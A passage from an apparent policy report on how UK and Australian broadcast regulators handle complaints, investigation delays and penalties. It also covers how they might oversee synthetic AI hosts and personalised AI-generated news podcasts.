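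Three GB News programmes in the summer of 2026 show the same thing on a smaller scale. Ofcom grouped 18,685 complaints into three cases, one per programme. It opened investigations into *Alex Armstrong Tonight* (12,315 complaints) and *The Saturday Five* (3,461), but did not pursue *Patrick Christys Tonight* (2,909). By 3 September, it had not announced the outcome of either investigation.

### Campaigns and petitions

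In January 2025, before the Armstrong case, a presenter on *Headliners*, another GB News programme, said that the "full inclusion" of LGBTQ+ people in a church would include paedophiles. The campaign group Good Law Project set up an online complaints tool, and Ofcom reported that the group gathered 71,851 complaints. That is more than Ofcom received directly about all programmes that year.

Ofcom did not include the complaints the group collected in its total for the programme, which was 1,391. It told Maher, in *‘More than 60,000’ complain over GB News LGBTQ+ ‘paedos’ comment*, that its figures cover individual complaints made through its official process, and it described the group's collection as a petition. GB News called the campaign "deliberate and orchestrated".

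The organised complaint was right about the code. After what Good Law Project described as more than six months of investigation, Ofcom found that the remark was highly offensive and that the context did not justify it. Good Law Project's *GB News, Alex Armstrong Tonight, 5 July 2026, 9pm* (2026) alleges that the channel repeated a similar claim nine months after that finding, and asks Ofcom to impose a sanction. If Ofcom had discarded organised complaints, it would have discarded a correct one in 2025, although it also had over a thousand direct complaints about the same remark.

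### Two explanations for low uphold rates

In *More than half of ITV complaints were about one show*, Cardiff University researchers Walsh, Perkins and Modell counted 33,108 British complaints to Ofcom and 9,602 to the BBC from January to August 2025. ITV's programmes accounted for 71.7% of the Ofcom complaints, and more than half of those were about *Love Island*. Ofcom rejected all the *Love Island* complaints.

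At the BBC, 52% of complaints were about the punk duo Bob Vylan's performance at the Glastonbury festival, and 72.9% of all complaints alleged a lack of impartiality. The BBC's complaints unit found that broadcasting the performance had broken its guidelines on harm and offence, but cleared the BBC of bias. Overall, Ofcom upheld 0.03% of complaints and the BBC upheld 4.6%.

Ofcom's uphold rate of 0.03% represents only about ten of 33,108 complaints, so it is less precise than it looks. Ofcom announced its *Headliners* decision after August. If it had announced the decision earlier and counted each of the 1,391 complaints involved as upheld, the rate would have been over 4%, close to the BBC's. An uphold rate is a poor guide to how strict a regulator is, because a single decision about a much-discussed programme can change it more than a hundredfold.

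One explanation for the low rates is that most complaints don't describe a breach, and this must be true of a large share of them. Viewers who think one *Love Island* contestant treated another badly may be right, but the code doesn't forbid broadcasters from showing unkind behaviour. Laura Rhea, Ofcom's director of standards and audience protection, gave MPs a similar explanation when they asked why none of 1,221 complaints about climate misinformation between 2020 and 2025 had succeeded. She said it was probably because broadcasters were "complying broadly with our rules".

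The climate figure is weak evidence for either side. In 2025/26 Ofcom found roughly one breach for every 610 cases it assessed. At that rate, even if each climate complaint had been a separate case, the expected number of breaches would be only two, with about a 13% chance of none. Because many of the cases involved several complaints, the most likely number of breaches would be zero. Ofcom's treatment of climate complaints is therefore consistent with its treatment of complaints in general, which may or may not be too lenient.

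For *Screen scandal*, Rusbridger's investigation for the magazine *The New World*, 20 journalists reviewed 15 hours of GB News's evening programmes from January 2026, along with an interview with Donald Trump from the previous November. Two reviewers watched each programme and scored its compliance with Ofcom's code from 0 to 5. The average score was 1.5. Nine of the 15 programmes had drawn no complaints to Ofcom.

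The reviewers knew which channel they were watching, and the magazine is openly hostile to it, so the low scores should be discounted somewhat. But nine programmes drew no complaints, and that finding does not depend on the scores. It suggests that a channel whose audience agrees with it will rarely draw complaints from that audience, which is the bias Cameron and Gordon described. If nobody complains about a programme and the regulator never assesses it, the regulator's threshold for investigating has no effect.

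The Trump interview is better evidence about the threshold because 32 people did complain. The interviewer did not challenge Trump's statement that climate change was a hoax. Ofcom decided not to pursue the complaints, partly because guests disputed some of his claims later in the programme. Chris Banatvala, Ofcom's founding director of standards, called the interview a test case that Ofcom had failed. Rusbridger contrasts Ofcom's decision with a ruling against the BBC for failing to challenge the former chancellor Nigel Lawson about climate science on the *Today* programme in 2017.

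Ofcom's results also suggest a high threshold for opening an investigation. Only one of the 25 investigations it completed in 2025/26, and four of 57 the year before, ended in a finding of no breach. This is consistent with Ofcom mostly investigating when it already expects to find a breach, since more cases should end with no breach found if it regularly investigated doubtful ones. The inference is limited because some investigations concern plain matters of fact and Ofcom discontinued others before reaching a decision.

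A lower threshold is possible. Ad Standards, which handles complaints about advertising in Australia, received 3,400 complaints in the first half of 2026, as AdNews' *Australians made more than 3,400 complaints about ads* (2026) reports. It sent 168 advertisements to its Community Panel, which found 56 of them in breach. The panel cleared the other two thirds, but the people who had complained about them at least got a formal decision. However, a 30-second advertisement takes far less work to judge than an hour of talk.

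Two bodies can also reach different conclusions about the same programme. The ABC's internal complaints ombudsman found a minor impartiality breach in an August 2024 broadcast, while ACMA found breaches of both accuracy and impartiality. The University of Technology Sydney newsletter *ABC breach, AI inventions, ending industry rules* (2026) notes that the ABC still does not accept that the programme was inaccurate.

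Both explanations are probably right about different complaints. Most of the *Love Island* complaints would fail under any reasonable threshold, while those about the Trump interview could have succeeded under a slightly lower one. In a fairer test than *The New World*'s, reviewers who did not know Ofcom's decisions would assess a random sample of the cases it had closed without investigating.

### AI-assisted complaints

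AI makes complaining easier. A person can describe what annoyed them in a sentence and receive a formal letter that cites the code. A campaign organiser can also give every supporter a differently worded version of the same objection. Earlier campaigns usually had to ask supporters to copy a text, and staff could recognise the copies. As recently as spring 2026, the ABC's board and executives received 56 identical complaints by email about one journalist's article, according to *ABC ombudsman declares Laura Tingle’s Israel analysis ‘duly impartial’* (2026).

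The best evidence that complaints are increasing comes from the ABC. *How AI helped flood the ABC with thousands of complaints* (Lee, 2026), an account of the ABC Ombudsman's annual report, reports that content complaints rose by 107% to 8,686 in 2025–26. The Ombudsman linked 5,259 of them, or 61%, to 48 organised campaigns, many of which objected to coverage of the conflicts in the Middle East. Fewer than 1% of the Ombudsman's findings were breaches. Lee explains that AI makes it harder to tell organised pressure from broad public concern, because it can make thousands of campaign emails look individually written.

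It is much less clear how much of the increase AI caused. The 5,259 figure counts complaints linked to campaigns, and a campaign can succeed without AI. The rise also starts from a low base. A 107% increase implies about 4,200 content complaints in 2024–25, but UTS (2024) reported 7,041 in 2023–24, more than double the previous year's total. A single episode of the discussion programme *Q+A* about Israel and Gaza produced 1,974 of the 5,014 complaint issues the Ombudsman reviewed in 2023–24. The 2025–26 total is 23% above the 2023–24 figure, and the war is an obvious cause of both peaks.

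Written complaints of all kinds to the ABC rose by only 3% to 18,738, below the 2023–24 total of almost 25,000. The rise was small because general complaints, on matters such as scheduling and personal taste, fell by 28% while complaints about programme content increased. Content complaints take longer to answer than complaints about a programme's time slot.

Fiona Cameron, the ABC's Ombudsman, told a royal commission on anti-Semitism that she saw "a definite trend towards campaign complaints" alleging pro-Palestinian coverage, which arrived weekly if not daily (AAP, *ABC, SBS news bosses to front anti-Semitism inquiry*). Her office finalised 19,000 complaints between October 2023 and May 2026, about 600 a month. She said she assessed each complaint on its merits and was not sure what the campaigns were meant to achieve.

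Other complaint bodies report similar problems but have few figures. South Africa's Advertising Regulatory Body believes that tools such as ChatGPT are behind a rise in hostile complaints that sound polished and authoritative, according to Press Portal's *Advertising Regulatory Body Highlights Challenge of Hostile Complaints* (2025). This is the staff's theory about their own correspondence, not a measurement. Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* (2026), a guide for public agencies, warns that AI-generated text may contain incorrect legal references and irrelevant information. Staff then have to work out what the person is unhappy about, so each complaint can take longer even if the number of complaints stays the same.

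The same guidance points out that AI can make complaining more accessible. The NSW Ombudsman has published research by the University of Newcastle on a complaints portal that would use generative AI to help people who speak English as a second language. Some of the extra complaints AI produces will therefore come from people who already had good grounds but could not easily write a formal letter. In New Zealand, WK used generative AI for part of his argument against The Platform, and the BSA upheld his complaint.

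### Ways to sort complaints

Grouping complaints by programme is the most effective way to handle a large number of complaints about one broadcast. It also works well for complaints written with AI, because staff match them by title and date, which stay the same however much the wording varies. However, staff can miss an unusual complaint within a group. Most people who objected to *Love Island* on 22 July 2025 wrote about bullying, but a few were concerned about a contestant's return to the villa. If one of the 2,509 complainants had pointed out a breach of some other rule, a member of staff would have had to notice it among the rest.

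Grouping complaints into cases saves little work when few of them are about the same programme. Ofcom's 738 complaints about on-demand services in 2025/26 fell into 638 cases, an average of about 1.2 complaints each. A campaign could spread complaints about broadcast television in the same way by using AI to transcribe a channel's output and draft a separate complaint about every programme. A thousand of these complaints would add about 12% to Ofcom's annual cases, whereas a thousand more about an episode that already had a case would add none.

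Staff can send one reply to everyone who used a campaign's template letter, but this fails when AI has reworded the letters, and it may miss an original point that someone added in the last paragraph. A regulator can instead supply its own template. The Western Australian guidance suggests that agencies give people a simple prompt for an AI tool, asking it to write a clear complaint in the person's own voice that says what happened and what they want done. For broadcasting, the prompt could also ask for the programme and time. A form that required the relevant clause of the code would exclude many people who know that something was wrong but have never read the code.

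Ofcom makes little use of identity checks. A request about *Headliners* asked how it removed repeated complaints and those from invented people or activists who had never watched the show. Ofcom replied that it had no specific guidance on the veracity or duplication of broadcasting complaints. It said that complaints are one way of alerting it to an issue and that their number is "not determinative".

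This is a reasonable position for a regulator that has the recording. A complaint from an invented person can still identify a real breach, and if numbers don't decide the outcome, a thousand fake complaints only waste staff time. Checking email addresses or limiting complaints per person would reduce that waste. Stricter checks would deter people with reason to be cautious, such as a station employee who knows that the newsreader is synthetic. WK received threats after The Platform published his name.

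Regulators who sort complaints by seriousness can deal with the most important cases first when time is short. Ofcom, for example, already gives extra weight to harm to children in its assessments. But regulators who sort this way will tend to neglect small breaches, even those a station repeats every day. They might never investigate an undisclosed synthetic voice reading accurate news. AI also makes the sorting less reliable if staff rely on the complainant's description, because a chatbot writing the complaint can easily add that children might have been listening.

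### What happens when the volume doubles

This example shows how a larger volume affects the attention each case gets. The workload is roughly Ofcom's, with 66,000 complaints in 8,500 cases, but the staff time is invented. In it, a team of six works 1,600 hours each a year, or 9,600 in total. Sorting each complaint into a case takes one minute, and screening each case takes 15. The team spends the remaining time on close reading, in which someone spends 90 minutes comparing the recording with the code.

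The share of cases that staff can read closely is

(total hours − sorting hours − screening hours) ÷ (1.5 × number of cases).

| | Present volume | Complaints double, same programmes | Complaints and cases both double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 8,500 | 8,500 | 17,000 |
| Hours sorting | 1,100 | 2,200 | 2,200 |
| Hours screening | 2,125 | 2,125 | 4,250 |
| Hours left for close reading | 6,375 | 5,275 | 3,150 |
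| Cases read closely | 4,250 | 3,517 | 2,100 |
| Share read closely | 50% | 41% | 12% |

If the extra complaints concern the same programmes, staff can group them, and the share falls only from 50% to 41%. If they concern different programmes, it falls to 12%, because sorting and screening take up time that staff would have spent on close reading. At about three times the present volume, no time would be left for close reading. If longer complaints raised screening time from 15 minutes to 20, the share would fall to 44% at the present volume.

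Whether the regulator then misses breaches depends on how well it screens complaints. Ofcom refers only about 30 cases a year for investigation, so 2,100 close readings would be plenty if screening reliably included those 30. If screening were no better than chance, staff would closely read only about four of the 30, compared with 15 at the present volume. Plausible AI-written complaints would push the number closer to four by making weak cases look strong.

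Ofcom does not appear to be near that point. In 2025/26 it completed assessments in an average of 6.7 working days, against a target of 15. In 2020/21 it dealt with 142,660 complaints, more than twice the recent number, but these formed only 11,778 cases, about 38% more than in 2025/26. A campaign spread across thousands of programmes could double the number of cases, an increase Ofcom has never had to deal with.

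## How long investigations take and what penalties follow

An investigation by Ofcom or ACMA takes three to five months on average, and in Australia a first breach of a code cannot lead to a fine. The best-documented case of a broadcaster repeatedly breaking the same rule is *The Kyle & Jackie O Show*, the breakfast programme on ARN's KIIS stations in Sydney and Melbourne. Its hosts, Kyle Sandilands and Jackie Henderson, were human, and the breaches concerned indecency. But ARN also owns CADA, and ACMA would have the same powers over a station that hid a synthetic host.

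### The Kyle & Jackie O Show

ACMA's *Statement of Reasons for Decision to Impose Additional Condition* (2026) lists three breaches of the decency rule by the programme's Sydney licensee before 2024. After the first finding, in July 2020, ACMA took no formal action because the station had a good record and had apologised on air. After two more findings in 2023, it accepted a two-year undertaking that a court could enforce. ARN hired a second censor to monitor the show, trained its staff, commissioned an independent assessment and sent ACMA a report every six months. It did everything it had promised, but the station broke the decency rule five more times in the undertaking's second year.

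| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 June 2024 | The show airs two sexually explicit segments, and a listener complains |
| August to December 2024 | The show airs four more programmes that ACMA later finds indecent |
| November 2024 | ACMA opens an investigation into the June programme |
| February and March 2025 | ACMA opens investigations into the later programmes |
| 28 March 2025 | ACMA finds that the June programme broke the decency rule |
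| 5 September 2025 | ACMA finds that the four later programmes broke it too |
| 11 November 2025 | ACMA gives notice that it intends to add conditions to the licence |
| 3 March 2026 | ARN takes the show off the air |
| 13 March 2026 | ACMA imposes the conditions for five years |
| May 2026 | The licensees enter an 18-month undertaking over late replies to complaints |

ACMA imposed the licence conditions 21 months after the June broadcast, although it had investigated that programme for less than five months. The investigation opened five months after the broadcast. When ACMA announced its finding in *Kyle & Jackie O Show breaches decency standards* (2025), it put off any enforcement until it had finished the newer investigations, which took until September. It then needed another six months to propose the conditions, hear ARN's objections and decide. Waiting let ACMA deal with a pattern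 instead of a single programme, but the station was under no new restriction in the meantime.

The findings did little to change the show. ACMA reviewed later broadcasts and saw no material change in the format. The station was still running "Tradie vs Lady", a segment that had featured in the breaches. ACMA's *Kyle & Jackie O Show breaches decency rules* (2025) counted 12 breaches that year by the two licensees. In it, the regulator's chair, Nerida O'Loughlin, said that ARN appeared "unwilling or unable to rein in these presenters".

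A quarrel between the hosts ended the programme. Sandilands criticised Henderson on air in February 2026, and she told ARN she could no longer work with him, according to AdNews' *Kyle & Jackie O show break up* (2026). ARN took the show off the air on 3 March, ten days before ACMA imposed the conditions. AdNews' *ARN sends Kyle Sandilands termination notice* (2026) reports that the company then ended his contract for "serious misconduct". ARN had known since November that conditions were likely, which may have made the show seem less worth saving, but ARN did not give this as a reason.

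Oehlmann (2026) reported in *Kyle Sandilands left ARN six months ago* that by September 2026 Sandilands was presenting his own show on a subscription app. ACMA's conditions also apply to any other programme either host presents on the ARN stations, but they bind only the licensees, so they do not apply to the app.

### What the new conditions require

Under the conditions, the Sydney station must comply with the decency rule and not air highly offensive content or strong and explicit sexual references in any programme featuring either host. It must also commission an independent audit of its compliance systems, training and contracts, and carry out the audit's recommendations unless ACMA agrees otherwise. The audit must go ahead even though the show has ended.

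ARN objected that the ban on explicit references was vague and went further than the industry's code. ACMA narrowed the wording, for example by removing innuendo, but kept the ban. A licence condition can therefore impose a stricter rule on one station than the industry has accepted. If a station broke the AI disclosure rule, ACMA could plausibly require it to announce its synthetic hosts on air, although the code lets other stations disclose theirs on a website.

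The May 2026 undertaking is milder. According to ACMA's *Enforcement action against Kyle & Jackie O Show licensees*, the Melbourne licensee had replied late to nine of 15 complaints between August and October 2024, and ACMA had already found it in breach of the same rule in March 2025. The undertaking requires the Sydney and Melbourne licensees to train staff and report on how they handle complaints. As ACMA describes it, the undertaking does not include a promise to reply on time, so the licensees could apparently miss more deadlines without breaching it.

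### Average investigation times

ACMA's investigations took an average of 5.2 months in the year to June 2026. This is a better guide than the quarterly averages, which vary because they cover few cases. The average was 5.9 months in the quarter to June 2025, then 5, 4.3, 8.2 and 4.7 months in the next four quarters. The 4.7 months is the time for a single case, the only investigation ACMA finished in the quarter to June 2026.

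Ofcom is faster but regularly misses its target for investigations. The table gives its averages in working days.

| | Target | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards investigation | 50 | 95.3 | 71.6 | 67.7 |
| Fairness or privacy adjudication | 90 | 90.7 | 82.8 | 93.3 |

The 67.7 working days amount to a little over three months. Someone whose cloned voice appeared in a programme would use the fairness and privacy procedure, which took over four months.

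Neither regulator's average covers the whole wait. In Australia a complainant must normally give the broadcaster up to 60 days to respond before going to ACMA, and ACMA's figure leaves out the time it spends choosing a penalty. In Britain a disputed assessment can take far longer than the investigation it leads to. Good Law Project's *Statement of Facts and Grounds* (2026) describes the group's complaints of 18 July 2025 about 11 programmes on the channel Talk that discussed transgender issues. Ofcom rejected them all in September, withdrew its decisions in November after the group challenged them, and in March 2026 opened an investigation into one programme, nine months after it had aired.

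Delay matters most in cases like a false report on the eve of an election. Even if Ofcom met its 50-day target, its finding would come long after people had voted.

### Penalties for a first breach

The remedies ACMA has for a breach of a code, such as an undertaking or a licence condition, do not include a fine, whether the breach is the station's first or its eighth. UTS (2026) explains how a case can nevertheless reach the Federal Court, which can impose civil penalties. If the station breaks an enforceable undertaking, ACMA can go to court at once. If ACMA has used a licence condition instead, the route is longer:

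1. The station breaks the code, and ACMA adds a condition to its licence.
2. The station breaks the condition, and ACMA issues a remedial direction, an order to put things right.
3. The station disobeys the direction, and ACMA can ask the court for a penalty.

UTS argues that ACMA could have sought a penalty for the 2024 broadcasts of *The Kyle & Jackie O Show* if it had imposed a licence condition in 2020 and issued a direction after the 2023 findings. The undertaking ACMA accepted in 2023 was no substitute, because ARN promised to hire and train people but not to obey the decency rule. The argument relies partly on hindsight, since a licence condition for a station with a clean record might have looked harsh in 2020. ACMA's decision to accept the 2023 undertaking is harder to defend, because it could have refused unless ARN also promised to comply with the code.

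ACMA's *New broadcasting rules for Kyle & Jackie O Show licensees* lists licence suspension or cancellation among the possible consequences of breaking the new conditions.

ACMA writes program standards itself, and they have more force than codes. The Sydney station 2UE paid a civil penalty of A$360,000 after its presenter John Laws failed to disclose commercial agreements as a standard required. Hiding a synthetic host would likewise keep listeners from knowing something about the presenter. But the industry put its AI disclosure rule in the code, so a station that deliberately hid a synthetic host could not be fined for a first offence. If ACMA moved the rule into a standard, it could seek a penalty much sooner.

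In Britain, Ofcom can consider a sanction if a breach is serious, deliberate, repeated or reckless, so a single breach can be enough. It can order the broadcaster to air a correction or a summary of the decision, forbid a repeat of the programme, impose a fine, or shorten, suspend or revoke the licence. It cannot revoke Channel 4's licence, and the BBC's public services have no licence to revoke. For most television licensees, the maximum fine under the Communications Act 2003 is the greater of £250,000 and 5% of qualifying revenue.

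Ofcom used these powers after GB News broadcast an hour of questions to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, on 12 February 2024. It found that the programme had broken the impartiality rules. *GB News may face statutory sanctions for breaches of due impartiality rules* (Wilkins, 2024) reports that Ofcom began the sanctions process in October because it considered the breach serious and repeated. At the end of that month, Ofcom announced a £100,000 fine, which it said it would not enforce until GB News's legal challenge was over. The case took under nine months from broadcast to fine, less than half as long as ACMA took to impose its conditions on KIIS.

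### GB News v Ofcom

Broadcasters can also ask a court to overturn a finding. GB News won such a challenge over two 2023 editions of *Jacob Rees-Mogg's State of the Nation*, whose host was then a Conservative MP. Rees-Mogg read out the verdict in a civil case against Donald Trump in one edition and interviewed a correspondent about killings in Nottingham in the other.

Ofcom's Rule 5.3 bars politicians from acting as newsreaders, interviewers or reporters in "any news programmes" unless there is an exceptional editorial reason. Ofcom found that Rees-Mogg had acted in one of these roles in breach of the rule. It also found that having a politician present the items breached Rule 5.1, which requires due impartiality in all news.

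The High Court quashed both decisions on 28 February 2025. *High Court overturns Ofcom's decisions on breach of due impartiality rules* (Wilkins, 2025) explains the two errors that the judge, Mrs Justice Collins Rice, identified. Ofcom had treated the show as both a news programme and a current affairs programme, but in law it could be only one. It was a current affairs programme, so Rule 5.3 did not apply. Rule 5.1 did apply to the news within it, but Ofcom had to consider the full context, including but not limited to a politician's presence, before deciding that an item was not impartial.

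Ofcom chose not to reinvestigate the two programmes. Its *Update on politicians as newsreaders, interviewers or reporters* (2025) shows that it dropped six other investigations, all into politicians who presented programmes. Only one of these investigations concerned GB News. The others involved Talk, the radio station LBC and a local television service, so GB News's victory also helped its competitors.

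Ofcom then proposed to extend Rule 5.3 to news in any type of programme. *Ofcom backs away from change to rule over politicians acting as presenters* (Tobitt, 2025) reported that broadcasters feared a "de facto ban" on politicians as presenters. Ofcom left the rule unchanged in October and rewrote its guidance instead (Ofcom, 2025). Under the new guidance, an MP's status would "likely be a relevant factor" when the MP presents news in a non-news programme, along with the subject and the MP's position on it. Settling what the rule meant took 29 months from the first broadcast.

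A station accused of hiding an AI voice could use similar arguments. In Australia, it could ask a court to hold ACMA to the ordinary meaning of "hosted", which the code leaves undefined. In Britain, after the GB News judgment, Ofcom would be unwise to call a synthetic voice materially misleading without considering what the voice said and what listeners understood.

### Pressure from the other side

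Good Law Project has challenged Ofcom in the High Court for rejecting nine of its complaints about Talk. One of its arguments could matter for synthetic presenters. It concerns Rule 5.7, which provides that "views and facts must not be misrepresented". According to the claim, Ofcom thinks an inaccuracy does not break this rule if the programme is still duly impartial, while Good Law Project reads the rule as a separate ban on misrepresentation.

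The rule on due accuracy covers only news. If Ofcom is right about Rule 5.7, an AI host on a talk show could state an invented statistic without breaking either rule, as long as guests gave other views. Rule 2.2, which bars materially misleading the audience, might still apply.

In October 2026 Banatvala, Ofcom's former standards chief, criticised its approach to politicians who present programmes. *Former Ofcom Standards Chief Condemns Watchdog's 'Two Tier' Approach to GB News* (Mortimer, 2026) reports his view that Ofcom has created a false distinction between news and current affairs, which lets partisan politicians front what are effectively news shows. In *How Ofcom let GB News corrupt British media*, Banatvala says Ofcom gave the new channel some leeway and now cannot rein it in. He also mentions a suggestion that Ofcom's defeat in court made it cautious.

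Ofcom had rejected the charge of double standards before. *Ofcom Confirms GB News Is Not Being Held to Different Rules* (Petley, 2024) quotes its statement that "the same rules and assessment process apply to all broadcasters". Its new chair, Ian Cheshire, answered less carefully when MPs asked him in October 2026 whether Ofcom was too lenient with GB News. He encouraged two of its critics to "set up a left-wing version of GB News", according to *Ofcom is not doing its job on impartiality* (Barnett, 2026).

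Banatvala's criticism of the distinction between news and current affairs applies partly to the High Court, which held that a programme cannot be both at once. But the judgment left Ofcom free to enforce Rule 5.1 case by case and to rewrite Rule 5.3, and Ofcom decided not to rewrite it. Cheshire's answer also doesn't explain how Ofcom applies the impartiality rules, which cover each channel separately, whatever its rivals broadcast.

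### Whether hiding an AI host pays

A station that cares only about money will hide a synthetic host if

gain from hiding it > probability of a finding × cost of a finding.

An Australian station that replaces one weekday presenter with AI would save roughly A$35,000 a year at most, based on Coombes's estimate for Thy's shift, which leaves out the cost of the software. In the earlier CADA example, the chance of at least one complaint was 36%. If half of such complaints go on to ACMA, ACMA investigates 15% of those (its rate for all matters in the first half of 2026), and it always finds a breach, the probability of a finding is 0.36 × 0.5 × 0.15, or 2.7%.

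There is no fine for a first breach. We assume that lawyers, training and reports cost A$50,000 and the station loses A$200,000 in advertising and goodwill.

| Situation | Gain from hiding the AI | Probability of a finding | Cost of a finding | Expected cost | Does hiding it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First breach of the code | A$35,000 | 2.7% | A$250,000 | A$6,750 | Yes |
| The same, plus a fine as large as 2UE's | A$35,000 | 2.7% | A$610,000 | A$16,470 | Yes |
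| The same as the first row, but ACMA checks stations itself | A$35,000 | 20% (assumed) | A$250,000 | A$50,000 | No |
| Listeners hardly mind a disclosed AI host | A$5,000 (assumed) | 2.7% | A$250,000 | A$6,750 | No |

On these figures, even a fine of A$360,000 would not deter the station, because ACMA would rarely find out. Raising the probability of a finding to 14% would deter it without any fine.

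The last row may be the most realistic. A station can obey the rule and keep its saving by putting a notice on its website, so hiding the AI gains it only the listeners or advertisers it would have lost by posting the notice. If few people would see or mind the notice, a weak penalty is enough to deter hiding the AI. Hiding it is worth the whole A$35,000 only if the station would have to go back to a human host once its audience knew.

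The estimate of reputational loss is the least certain. When GB News tried to stop Ofcom from imposing a sanction over the Sunak programme, its barristers said publication would cause "irreparable damage" to its reputation. The judge thought the likely impact "overstated", Parke reported in *GB News loses High Court bid to block Ofcom sanction*. CADA's audience figures showed no sign of a loss after the press exposed Thy.

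A journalist can also damage a station's reputation even if the regulator makes no finding. If the chance of exposure in the press were 20%, the assumed loss of A$200,000 would add A$40,000 to the expected cost, which is more than the saving. If exposure cost the station A$20,000 instead, it would add only A$4,000.

ARN's dispute with Kyle Sandilands shows how small regulatory costs can be compared with commercial ones. AdNews' *ARN settles with Kyle Sandilands for $12m* (2026) reports that the company agreed to pay him A$12.09 million after ending his contract. ACMA's findings about his show had brought no fine. The show's hosts had reportedly signed a ten-year, A$100 million contract in 2023, and advertisers paid premium prices for its slots, so ARN had strong reasons to tolerate a few adverse findings.

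### When the presenter is software

A licensee that replaces a human presenter with software is still liable, but it has to control the presenter differently. UTS explains that stations use contracts to make human presenters follow the rules. They would need similar terms with an AI supplier, such as a right to see what had changed in an update. ACMA doubted whether ARN could control Sandilands, but a station would not have that excuse with a synthetic host, because it can read the host's script before it airs and drop the host without paying a settlement.

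A station that uses AI presenters can still have a commercial motive to break the rules. In documents filed with the Federal Court, Sandilands described his role as "deliberately outrageous and often offensive". A station that thought outrage attracted listeners could instruct an AI system to produce it.

ACMA would have to write its licence conditions differently for an AI presenter. The KIIS conditions name two people, but a condition that named Thy would achieve little, because the station could give the same system another name and voice within an hour. The condition would have to cover every programme that used the system, or any synthetic host on the station. The audit condition would need fewer changes, since it already covers systems, processes and supply contracts.

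A human newsreader who misunderstands a story may repeat the mistake for a morning, but a fault in a shared AI system can recur in every bulletin the system produces. Suppose 20 stations each air 24 bulletins a day from one system, and one bulletin in 1,000 contains the same kind of error. Over 5.2 months, the average length of an ACMA investigation, the stations would air about 76,000 bulletins, and about 76 would contain the error. Listeners in different cities might each hear one error and have no reason to suspect a pattern.

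ACMA counts breaches separately for each licensee, which is how five editions of *The Kyle & Jackie O Show* produced nine decency breaches in Sydney and Melbourne. A single false script broadcast on all 20 stations could therefore produce 20 breaches. None could lead directly to a fine, but ACMA could add a condition to every licence at once.

Corrections can spread just as quickly. Once engineers have found the cause, they can change the system for all 20 stations in an afternoon and run old stories through it to check that the error has gone. ARN, by contrast, had to use training and extra censors to change what two presenters chose to say live on air. But a later update from the supplier could bring the fault back, so an undertaking should require the station to repeat the test after each update. It should also require the station to keep the script, instructions and software version behind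 each bulletin, because investigators cannot recover these from a recording.

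## Why personalised generated media is harder to oversee

When 20 stations air the same false script, anyone who heard it can point to the same words. A service that generates a separate bulletin for each listener may repeat a mistake in thousands of different wordings, each heard by one person. Nobody else can confirm what that person heard unless the provider kept a copy.

### How a service makes a personalised bulletin

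The Washington Post launched *Your Personal Podcast* in its mobile app in December 2025. Digiday's *The Washington Post debuts AI-personalized podcasts to hook younger listeners* describes how software chooses about four stories based on each listener's reading and listening history and the topics they follow. AI turns them into a conversation between two synthetic hosts, who spend less than two minutes on each story. Listeners can also choose the topics, the pair of hosts and a length of four to eight minutes. The podcast changes during the day as news comes in. The Post developed it with ElevenLabs, whose software also cloned the voice for Thy.

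Something can go wrong at every stage of this process.

| Stage | What the service does | How an error or bias can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Source material | Collects news articles | An article is wrong or one-sided, or its publisher corrects it after the software has copied it |
| User profile | Records what the person reads, plays and follows | The selection leaves out an important story because the person rarely reads about that subject |
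| Script | Condenses the articles into speech | The model invents a quotation, credits it to the wrong person or adds an opinion |
| Synthetic voice | Reads the script aloud | The voice mispronounces a name, or gives a doubtful claim the same confident tone as a fact |
| Delivery | Plays the current version in the app | The person hears an outdated version, or never receives the correction |

The choice of sources can change a bulletin's slant even if the script is faithful to them. For *Plotting with podcasts*, the *Columbia Journalism Review* made AI podcasts about Donald Trump's November 2024 nomination of Matt Gaetz as attorney general. The version made only from conservative-leaning news sites was more positive about the nomination than the one made from mainstream coverage. A listener who received only one version could not have noticed the difference.

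When a user profile causes a bulletin to leave out a story, the omission is even harder to notice, because every sentence in the bulletin may be true. Listeners worry about missing stories in this way. Craig Robertson of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism told the news site Semafor that people "don't want to feel like they're out of the loop".

### Personalised services in late 2026

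In its annual statement on AI, Ofcom (2026) cites BBC Sounds' trial of AI for "personalised streams of audio content" as an example of how the sectors it regulates now use the technology. This was probably a football pilot from 2025. The BBC explains in Broadcast's *AI will be used to organise and reformat articles into scripts* that the pilot turns existing reports into audio, partly so that fans with visual impairments can listen to news of their club. The BBC wanted to test whether synthetic voices could make content more personal, but said it had no plans to use them routinely.

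The BBC already uses a synthetic voice to produce a weather forecast for every postcode district in the UK four times a day, according to its *What we’re doing with AI*. With roughly 3,000 districts, that makes about 12,000 forecasts a day, more than any listener or regulator could hear. The risk is fairly low because software can check each forecast against the weather data, but a news script has no comparable set of figures to check it against.

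The Washington Post had much more trouble. Tani (2025) reports in *'Iterate through'* that the newspaper tested its podcast three times before launch and that between 68% and 84% of the scripts failed. Testers were told to fail a script when in doubt, so the share with real errors was probably lower. The internal review concluded that more small changes to the prompts were unlikely to help much without adding risk. The product team still recommended releasing the podcast, with a label saying it was unfinished and could contain errors.

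After the launch, four staff members described mispronounced names, misattributed or invented quotations, and scripts that presented a source's opinion as the paper's own. The Post replied that the product was still in public beta testing. Chappell (2025) notes in *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI* that the app advises listeners to "verify information". That is difficult to do while driving. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Behind the AI in the Newsroom* (2026) described the paper in May as still experimenting with personalised podcasts.

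The Post's errors became public through its own journalists, much as Thy did through a tip. The journalists could compare a script with articles they had written or edited, but most listeners hadn't read the originals.

Other companies offer similar products. Yahoo began releasing an almost identical one in the same week, according to Semafor's *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*. Amazon lets US customers of its Alexa+ assistant request a podcast on almost any topic and receive it within minutes. Alexa draws on more than 200 news publications. Amazon is also considering personalised news briefings.

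### Podcasts with almost no audience

A mass-produced podcast is public, and everyone who downloads an episode can hear the same file. But AI has made episodes so cheap to make that a producer can publish thousands with hardly any listeners each. As with personalised media, this leaves few people who could complain about any one item.

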